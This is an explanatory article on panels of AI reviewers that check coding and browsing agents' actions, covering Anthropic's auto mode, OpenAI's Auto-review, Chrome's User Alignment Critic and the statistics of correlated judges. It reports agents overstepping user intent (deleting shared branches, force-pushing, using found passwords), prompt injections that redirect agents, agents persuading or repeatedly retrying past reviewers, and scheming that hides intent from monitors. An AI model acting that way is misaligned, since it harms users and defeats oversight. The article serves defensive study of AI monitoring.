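# Panels of independent AI judges and critics for checking what AI agents decide

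## What a panel of AI judges and critics is, and what it is for

A panel of AI judges and critics is a group of AI models that reviews another AI system's proposed action or finished work before it takes effect. Several critics each look for a particular kind of fault, and one judge reads their reports and must commit to a verdict. The idea draws on older research into grading chatbot answers automatically and supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check, and agents have made it a practical concern.

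Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a working definition of an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages. Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent that writes and changes software. When an agent runs a bad command, something has already changed, so the user can't simply ignore it like a bad answer from a chatbot.

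### Why agents are hard to check

The obvious safeguard is to ask the user before each action, and Claude Code does so by default. Users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of what agents do is harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. But someone who approves harmless actions all day will find it harder to notice a harmful one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this "approval fatigue" and adds that agents produce material faster than their users can meaningfully review it. Attackers may come to exploit this too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear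 reviewers down.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files.

Very few of the interruptions matter. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. Of these, 720 would have interrupted the user, and an automatic reviewer refused 7 of those 720.

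As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they are still watching it. But people had some part in only 67% of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

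Reading the record afterwards is no easier. In 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of agents. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. METR's team gave much of the reading to AI models and spent roughly $400,000 on it.

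Even a person with plenty of time may be unable to tell whether an action is sound. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, yet it runs whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. Finished work has the same problem. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) altered five documented behaviours in each of several software projects, keeping only alterations that left the existing tests passing. One alteration replaces a scoring rule that requires an exact match with one that accepts similar meaning, which changes what the scores measure even though every test still passes.

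Scalable oversight is the problem of how to supervise AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes the aim as enabling weaker but trustworthy overseers to constrain stronger systems. The possible overseers it lists include humans, smaller models and "ensembles of imperfect evaluators", and a panel of AI judges and critics is one such ensemble.

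### The parts of a panel

A critic is a model that looks for faults in a proposed action or output and reports them, without deciding the outcome. A specialist is a critic that looks for one kind of fault, or that has evidence and tools the others lack. The committed judge is the one model that reads the critics' reports and must issue a verdict: approve, refuse or escalate. Escalating means passing the decision to a person or to a check that uses more resources. The panel is all the critics and judges that review one decision.

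A critic differs from a judge in authority, though the two may well be copies of the same model. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) distinguishes reviewers who may only advise, those who may reject a decision on specified grounds, and those who may replace any decision. Identically worded recommendations can lead to different outcomes depending on which of these powers the reviewer has.

Two rates describe how well a panel works. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful or wrong decisions that the panel lets through. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable decisions that it blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, to a panel with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The panel lets two harmful actions through and blocks the other eight, but it also blocks about 50 of the 990 acceptable ones,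 so most of the actions it blocks are acceptable. Judging a panel requires both rates, because a panel could reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything or a false-alarm rate of zero by approving everything.

### One review from start to finish

In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same body of code; programmers keep some branches on their own machines and share others through a server. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by matching a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic blocks such commands because the request was vague, the deletion is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

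An AI agent can do more than its user expects without malice or a security breach. Software practitioners who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did so while staying inside the workspace they had been given.

In Anthropic's product, a single model reviews a command like this one before it runs. Suppose a panel reviews it instead. The software that runs the agent holds the command back and sends it, with the user's request, to three critics, none of which sees what the others write.

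The first critic checks what the user authorised. The user named no branches and did not mention the server, and under Anthropic's rules "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch delete. The critic reports that the command goes beyond the request. Authorisation warrants a separate critic because, when Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its reviewer had let through, the reviewer had in most cases recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

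Another critic checks whether anyone could undo the deletion. Losing a branch does little harm if its changes are already in the main code or a colleague still has a copy. If the critic has access to the repository, it might find that nine of the twelve branches on the list are already merged into the main code, while the other three hold work that exists nowhere else on the server. It would then report that the loss of that work may be permanent.

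The security critic looks for exposed passwords, data leaving the company and disabled safeguards. It finds none, and reports that.

The judge now has two objections and one clearance. The clearance does not offset the objections because it concerns a different question. The judge can therefore refuse or escalate. If it refuses, it tells the agent why, and the agent can limit itself to merged branches on the user's own machine. If it escalates, it asks the user whether they want to delete the twelve branches from the shared server, including three that contain unmerged work.

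Whether a refusal is correct depends on what the user meant, which no reviewer knows. If the judge approves when the user meant only local branches, that is a miss, and colleagues may lose their work. Refusing when the user did want the server cleared is a false alarm, which wastes perhaps a minute. Caution is easy to justify here because a miss does so much more harm than a false alarm, but in many other decisions the difference is smaller.

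### Voting, pooling and debating

The words "panel", "jury" and "committee" cover at least three arrangements, and a result from one may not hold for another.

In a voting panel, every judge does the whole job alone, and a rule combines the verdicts. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, had three small models from three companies grade answers to factual questions. They measured agreement with human graders by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On one set of questions the panel scored 0.763, against 0.627 for GPT-4, a much larger model, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel's best member scored 0.749 by itself, so combining the verdicts added little, and most of the advantage over GPT-4 came from members that happened to suit the task. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) uses a majority vote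 of three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to decide whether an agent did its part of a task. If a panel like this voted on the branch deletion, each judge would weigh authorisation, reversibility and security together, and two approvals would delete the branches whatever the third judge had found.

When critics pool their findings for a judge, they divide the work and give reasons along with their conclusions, so one well-founded objection can decide the case. The first version of *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argued for dividing the work because a single model asked to assess every aspect in one pass tends to return coarse scores. Some systems combine findings by a fixed rule instead of using a judge. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), several models read an agent's full history before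 it submits a simulation job, and each answers Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious. A single Reject sends the work back for revision and a single Malicious fails it, even if most of the models answer Pass.

Debaters answer one another before a judge decides. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, describes CourtEval, in which a grader proposes a score, a critic attacks it, a defender argues for the work under review, and the grader then revises the score. In the branches example, a defender might argue that "old branches" plainly includes those on the server, and the critic would have to respond. This kind of exchange can expose a weak objection, but it can also lead a reviewer to drop a sound one.

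The survey's November version classifies such systems by how information moves. In its terms, a system is parallel when reviewers work separately until something combines their assessments, sequential when later stages build on earlier ones, and reciprocal when reviewers revise after reading each other's work. An early mistake in a sequential system can constrain every later judgement, and agreement in a reciprocal system can suppress useful minority evidence. Critics who report to a committed judge work in parallel, but the judge comes after them in sequence. A judge who sees only their reports cannot recover what all of them overlooked.

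### Origins, 2018 to 2024

The design in which AIs argue with each other came first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two agents argue in short statements before a human judge, on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For systems that act in the world, the paper envisaged one debate per action during training, after which the agent could act without a debate. Present-day panels instead review an agent's decisions while it is in use.

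Later work developed AI critics and AI judges separately. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) showed that people given a model's written critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries, which supported the hope that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of language models as judges. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. They also found judges that favoured the first answer or the longer one.

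McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic at OpenAI called CriticGPT. It caught more deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. These early critics learned from human ratings or examples. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for either by rewarding a critic when its feedback led another model to correct its code.

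### What several reviewers could add to one

The simplest reason to use a panel is the hope that the judges' chance errors will cancel out. If three judges each get one case in five wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about one case in ten. If they all get the same cases wrong, the majority is still wrong in one case in five, and the panel costs three times as much as a single judge. Language models tend to share mistakes, so the second possibility has to be taken seriously.

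The better reason to give critics different jobs is wider coverage, because a model with one question to answer is less likely to skip it. Here too, the critics have to differ in what they actually do. Yu reports that in ChatEval, a system in which several models discuss the quality of an answer, the benefit shrank when all the models received the same role. Different titles may not be enough, and You et al. do not count a system as collaborative checking if it only changes the reviewers' persona names while each repeats the same overall scoring. A critic asked whether an action can be reversed, for example, can do little of that job without access to the repository.

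Disagreement between reviewers is itself useful because it marks out cases that may deserve a person's time, whereas a single verdict gives little hint of which cases are doubtful. Agreement is harder to interpret. You and colleagues caution that it does not by itself establish calibrated confidence, meaning confidence that matches how often the verdicts are right. Three copies of one model, shown the same delete command and given no way to inspect the server, might well approve it unanimously because nothing they were shown would reveal the three branches with unmerged work.

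## Choosing which actions to review and what the reviewer sees

A panel can catch faults only in the actions that reach it, and only with the evidence it gets, no matter how many reviewers it has. Its designers therefore have to decide early which actions to hold for review and what to show the reviewer. The best-documented examples are three products in everyday use: Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, OpenAI's Auto-review for its coding agent Codex, and the User Alignment Critic in Google's Chrome browser. Each is a single reviewing model or a short sequence of checks, rather than a full panel with specialists who report to a judge.

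### Which actions go to review

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and search, run without review, as do commands the user has approved in advance. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because programmers can inspect them afterwards through version control, the software that records each change to the code. Everything else goes to the reviewing model, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

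Advance approvals can undo this arrangement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands through. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command to a programming language such as Python, which permits nearly as much in practice. Codex users also approve commands in advance. Trębacz and colleagues found one configuration file that always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

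Auto mode suspends these broad rules because they would keep the reviewer from seeing the commands that could do the most damage. Narrow rules, such as one that lets the project's tests run, still apply. Anthropic acknowledges that even a narrow rule can let through a destructive option that its writer did not foresee. Users can send almost every shell command to the reviewer instead, but this delays each command.

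OpenAI uses a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent's commands run, to determine which actions need review. By default, Codex can read files, edit them within a chosen folder and run local commands, but it cannot access the network. Actions within these limits need no review. When an action needs to go beyond them, Codex asks for permission, and the request goes to Auto-review instead of the user.

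In the snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 went to review because they had to leave the sandbox. The reviewer denied seven. The agent carried on by a safer route after four of those denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. The reviewer therefore reduced the number of times a user would be interrupted from 720 to three. The proportions depend heavily on how the user has set up the sandbox.

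These two ways of choosing which actions to review leave different gaps. The branch deletion from Anthropic's log would reach either reviewer, because it is a shell command and needs the network. But if the agent deletes new files in the project folder that are not yet in version control, Codex can allow it without review because the deletion crosses no boundary. Claude Code sends the deletion to the reviewer if the agent uses a shell command. A sandbox works better when nobody can tell what a command will do. It blocks a script from connecting to send data out, whatever the code looks like, whereas a reviewer has to work out the script's effect from the text. Claude Code users can also combine auto mode with an optional sandbox.

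Chrome's agent works on live websites, where a single click may spend money. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planning model that reads web pages and picks the next step, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart. The User Alignment Critic checks every step before the browser carries it out.

### Two looks at the same action

An action that reaches auto mode's reviewer goes through up to two stages. The same model handles both and sees the same material, with only the last instruction changed. In the first stage, it is instructed to lean towards blocking and must answer with a single word, block or allow. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, it reviews it again in the second stage, reasoning step by step before it decides.

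The second look can clear an action that the filter flagged, but it never sees one that the filter let through. Adding it can therefore only lower the false-alarm rate and raise the miss rate. Anthropic measured both effects:

| Test cases | What the figures count | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
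| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

A tool call is a single request by the agent to run a command or use another program. With the filter alone, an agent that made a hundred ordinary calls would have eight or nine refused, which would make it tiresome to use. The second look removes nearly all of these refusals, but it also causes the reviewer to miss about nine of the 52 overeager actions instead of three or four.

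An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it happened to find. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. With so few, the true miss rate could be well above or below 17%. The figures date from March 2026, when the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it now runs on Sonnet 5 by default.

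Most of the misses that Anthropic examined are the misjudgements of consent mentioned earlier. For example, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request (a set of proposed changes to shared code). The agent then force-pushes, which overwrites the recorded history of a branch, and the reviewer takes the user's request as permission for it. In other cases, the reviewer treats a single earlier approval of something similar as covering the new action. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

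Under Anthropic's current rules, a user's approval normally covers one action and must name what makes that action dangerous. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, for example, but "clean up the repo" does not. The reviewer must still interpret what the user wrote, and it tends to fail at this step. Anthropic has removed the step for data leaks, which the reviewer is supposed to refuse whatever the user has said. A user who wants to send the data must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

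### How people did on the same task

Anthropic describes auto mode as a large improvement for users who would otherwise switch off all checks, and arguably a step back for those who read every prompt carefully. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how many people do read them carefully.

The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

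Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it when announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the result. Some features of the design probably helped auto mode. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad approval. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the study barely tested the ambiguous requests on which auto mode's reviewer does worst. Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rate for either side. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is too wide for these features alone to explain, and the decline over a session is what approval fatigue would produce.

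Adding a person as a second reviewer would have caught few of auto mode's misses. Auto mode let through 116 commands that it should have blocked, and the testers blocked only six of those, so requiring approval from both would still have left 110 misses.

People may be more useful reviewing an agent's plans than approving its individual commands. Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Many of those rejections presumably concern taste or design rather than safety, but they show that users read plans before answering. That makes the plan a better place than the individual command to ask what a user wants.

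Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

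### Keeping the agent's words away from the reviewer

Auto mode's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or tool results, such as the contents of a file or web page. Anthropic withholds the prose because an agent can use it to argue for its actions. If the agent writes that the user implicitly approved a deletion, the reviewer may accept the claim.

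The reviewer does not see tool results because they could contain a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the agent will read. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The reviewer never sees the file, so its instructions cannot sway the verdict. The reviewer sees only that the agent is trying to send passwords to an outside address, though the user did not ask it to.

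In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse on the overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic guesses that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence on the decision. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that the user had plainly requested. A reviewer needs to see the user's request to tell an authorised deletion from an unauthorised one.

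This prevents the reviewer from knowing where the agent's information came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" on a shared computing cluster and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. The reviewer also cannot learn from the agent's checks. If the agent runs a command to find out whether a code repository is public, the reviewer sees the command but not its result.

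Anthropic addresses part of this problem by having Claude Code gather certain facts for the reviewer. Before a command that would discard unrecorded work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and reports the result to the reviewer. It also reports whether the destination of a code upload is public or private. The agent does not write these facts, and they don't arrive as prose from a web page, so they give an attacker much less to work with than full tool results would.

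Some evidence suggests that the added facts help. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had withheld. These attacks were deliberately malicious, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. More context made the reviewer worse in the earlier test, so together the two results suggest that the source of the context matters more than the amount.

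Another remedy is to make the agent write the missing evidence into the action. For example, an agent may issue a command to delete a folder but give the folder's location only as a variable whose value is set elsewhere. If the reviewer cannot see that value, it blocks the command. The agent can then reissue the command with the full path, so the reviewer can judge what would be deleted.

Withheld context also causes problems when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instructions appear where the user's request would normally be, so whatever they contain looks authorised. Anthropic therefore reviews the task at the handover, when the reviewer can still compare it with what the user asked for. When the second agent finishes, the reviewer checks everything that agent did, in case a prompt injection compromised it while it was working. If the result looks suspicious, the first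 agent still receives it, but with a warning.

If a user writes "don't push", meaning the agent must not upload its changes, the reviewer treats this as a prohibition and rereads it at each check. But Claude Code shortens the record of a long session to save space, which may remove that message. Anthropic advises users who need certainty to write a fixed rule, which the software enforces without consulting a model.

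### OpenAI's fuller view and Chrome's narrower one

Auto-review shows its reviewer much more. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives a compact record that typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action the agent wants permission to take. The record excludes the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer is itself a Codex agent and can look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. It could therefore find out who owned "job abc123", which auto mode's reviewer could not. However, it also reads text that the agent wrote and text that an attacker may have planted.

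Trębacz and colleagues tested this reviewer mostly on synthetic cases, because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the harmful cases (its recall) in the category of overeager actions, which here covers unintended transfers of data, weakened security and irreversible operations. The resulting miss rate of 9.7% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because only Anthropic's cases came from real sessions.

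Auto-review's recall was 99.3% on prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Recall fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering were included, although the researchers judged that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to deserve a denial. Auto-review scored 96.1% on the hard version of the MonitoringBench test, where it got credit if it would have rejected any one action in the agent's whole run. That is easier than catching each harmful action.

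The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's users had approved. Some of the 0.9% it refused may have been correct refusals rather than false alarms, since people approve requests so readily.

OpenAI's own testers, human and automated, found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands that the user had not approved, and the company does not expect any system of this kind to give guarantees. Trębacz and colleagues also say that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. They recommend other monitoring for that risk, including monitoring the model's written reasoning.

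Of the systems discussed here, Chrome's shows its reviewer the least. Parker explains that the User Alignment Critic sees only metadata describing the proposed action, and none of the web page's unfiltered content. It vetoes the action if it decides that the action doesn't serve the user's stated goal. Google Cloud describes the Critic the same way, as part of Chrome auto browse.

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, and a fake customer review on the page contains instructions to send the user's address to a stranger. The planning model may follow these instructions. The Critic sees only that the agent is about to send someone a message while shopping for a T-shirt, and it can reject the action on that basis. But if the page lists a counterfeit shirt beside the genuine one, adding either to the cart fits the goal equally well, and the Critic can't tell them apart.

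Parker claims that the web cannot poison the Critic directly. An attacker could still get past it indirectly, by fooling the planning model into proposing harmful actions that look relevant to the task. Chrome's other defences partly address this. Chrome restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task, with a variant of the Critic deciding whether a new site qualifies, and another model scans each page for injected instructions. Parker reports no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the Critic, so the case for it rests on its design.

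### What a reviewer loses with less context

The three products answer the same question differently:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review | User Alignment Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Actions that need to leave the sandbox | Every action the planner proposes |
| Sees | User's messages, tool calls, project instructions, selected facts | User's messages, agent's visible updates, tool calls and results | User's goal and a description of the action |
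| Does not see | Agent's prose, tool results | Agent's hidden reasoning | Content of the web page |

A reviewer that sees less context is harder to mislead, because an attacker or a persuasive agent has fewer ways to influence it, but it is also less able to tell where things came from. The right amount of context depends on which fault is most likely. Chrome's choice to limit context makes sense on the open web, where anyone can plant text. An agent working on a company's own servers is more likely to confuse one job or branch with another, and a reviewer that cannot see the results of the agent's queries will struggle to notice.

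One test compares two of the products, but it shows little about whether withholding tool results from the reviewer helps. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. However, the Claude models hardly needed a reviewer, since attacks on them succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with all the permission checks off.

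Without any reviewer, 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so the sandbox and Auto-review together stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review, which may do better.

A panel's designer could show critics different information, for example by giving the tool results to one critic and withholding them from another. The judge would then have to consider that an attacker may have influenced the first critic through those results, and that the second may have objected only because it lacked information.

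### What happens after a refusal

All three products send a refusal back to the agent and let it try something else, because if every refusal ended the session, even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would cut long tasks short. In auto mode, a false alarm usually means the agent has to retry once. OpenAI found that Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it received.

Unless the reviewer explains a refusal, the agent can only guess at what to change. Auto-review returns its reasons. Auto mode usually names just the rule that the action broke, such as the one on leaking data, and Chrome's Critic gives the planning model feedback for revising its plan. But the reason can also help an agent get around the refusal, so both coding products instruct the agent not to do this. OpenAI tells Codex not to pursue the same outcome indirectly, and either to continue with a materially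 safer alternative or to stop and ask the user.

Instructions alone won't stop an agent that keeps trying, and each new attempt gives an imperfect reviewer another chance to approve something harmful. If each harmful attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed, and a 98% chance with twenty. Real attempts are not independent, because a reviewer that refuses a command once will probably refuse a similar one. But an agent that varies its approach gets new chances, so the products limit how often it can try.

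After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user about actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves one. Auto-review ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. Chrome's planner can return control to the user after repeated failures, but Parker doesn't say how many.

An agent running unattended has no user to ask. In March 2026, Anthropic handled this by ending the run when it reached the limit. Now the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working. This avoids losing a night's work to a few false alarms, but it also removes the limit on attempts for unattended agents, which can then keep proposing harmful actions until the reviewer misses one.

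A reviewer may also fail to give a verdict because a connection drops or its reply makes no sense. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a refusal and does not run the action, which is the safer default. OpenAI reports timeouts to the agent separately from denials and explains that a timeout does not show the action is unsafe. Otherwise the agent might abandon a sound approach because of a network fault.

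Users can overrule a refusal, within limits. In Codex, a user can approve one denied action for a single retry. Auto-review checks the retry and takes the user's approval into account, but it can still refuse if OpenAI's policy does not let users override that kind of denial. Claude Code users can mark a blocked action for another try or state in a new message exactly what they want.

Some actions go to a person for approval whether or not a model objects. Chrome's agent asks before it visits banking or medical sites, which the browser recognises from a list, and before it signs in with a saved password. It is also meant to pause before purchases, payments and messages, but a model has to recognise those actions. Claude Code users can write similar rules, for example to require their approval before every upload of code. Such a rule matches commands that begin with particular words, so if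 the agent phrases the same upload differently, the rule won't apply and the action will go to the reviewing model instead of the person.

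## Choosing the judges: how many independent opinions a panel holds

A second judge is useful only when it catches something the first one missed, so the benefit of adding judges depends on how much their errors differ. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, describes the best case, and panels of language models have so far fallen well short of it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters err independently, so one voter's mistake gives no clue about whether the others are wrong. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

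If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and exactly two are right in another 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%. With five judges the figure rises to 83.7%, and with nine to 90.1%. Two extra judges can change the result only when the existing ones are split by a single vote, and they correct a wrong majority more than twice as often as they overturn a right one.

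The effect reverses when judges are right less than half the time. If each judge catches only 40% of a certain kind of attack, a majority of three catches 35% of them and a majority of nine catches 27%. A panel can therefore do well on average and still miss more of the attacks its members are worst at catching than a single judge would.

Independence is the assumption that language models break. Suppose that on 39% of cases all the judges copy one shared opinion, which is right 70% of the time, and that they judge the remaining cases independently. Each judge is still right 70% of the time, but the majority improves more slowly:

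| Judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared opinion on 39% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.4% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 82.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 88.3% |

On the shared cases, a panel of any size gives only one independent opinion. That opinion is wrong on 30% of those cases, or 11.7% of all cases, and adding judges cannot correct those errors. This is an illustration and not a fit to data, since real judges share errors in messier ways.

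### Counting effective votes

The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if they err together only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. Two judges who are each wrong on 30% of cases would both be wrong on 9% of cases if their errors were independent, and on 17% if their errors had a correlation of 0.39.

The effective number of votes turns this correlation into a panel size. Mark each judge 1 on a case it gets wrong and 0 on a case it gets right, and average the marks across k judges. If one judge's marks have variance v and the average correlation between judges is r, the variance of the sum contains k terms of size v and k × (k − 1) terms that average r × v. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average, which is v × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k. For n independent judges, the variance would be v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

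effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Every judge counts as a full vote when the average correlation r is 0, and the whole panel counts as one vote when r is 1. Between those values, the number of effective votes can't exceed 1 / r, so a panel with an average correlation of 0.39 has fewer than 2.6 effective votes even if it has a thousand members.

The number of effective votes measures how much averaging steadies the result, and we can't simply use it in Condorcet's theorem to predict accuracy. In the shared-opinion example, any two judges have a correlation of exactly 0.39, so nine judges have 2.18 effective votes, yet their majority is almost as accurate as that of five independent judges.

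### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three collections. For MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct.

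Kohli also simulated a panel whose members had the same individual error patterns on easy, medium and hard items but voted independently. The real panel fell far below it:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the nine-judge majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single member | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
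| Accuracy of the simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The panel's majority vote beat its best judge only on MNLI, by 0.2 percentage points, a gap that could be due to chance. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy made almost no difference.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Independent judges would have produced fewer than one such item. The nine gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% when at least one judge disagreed. Agreement is therefore informative, but much less so than it would be among independent judges. Independent judges this accurate would be wrong about once in 5,000 unanimous verdicts, while Kohli's panel was wrong about once in eleven.

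People shared fewer errors than the models on the same items. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, less than half the models' figure. Kohli drew ten labels at random from the hundred available for each item and treated the annotators as interchangeable. The estimate therefore leaves out any lasting resemblance between particular people and may overstate their independence.

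Changing the instructions did not make the models more independent. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and raised the randomness of the models' answers, and the effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, the effective number fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy also fell. Kohli did not try giving the judges different roles or different evidence.

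### How far the result carries

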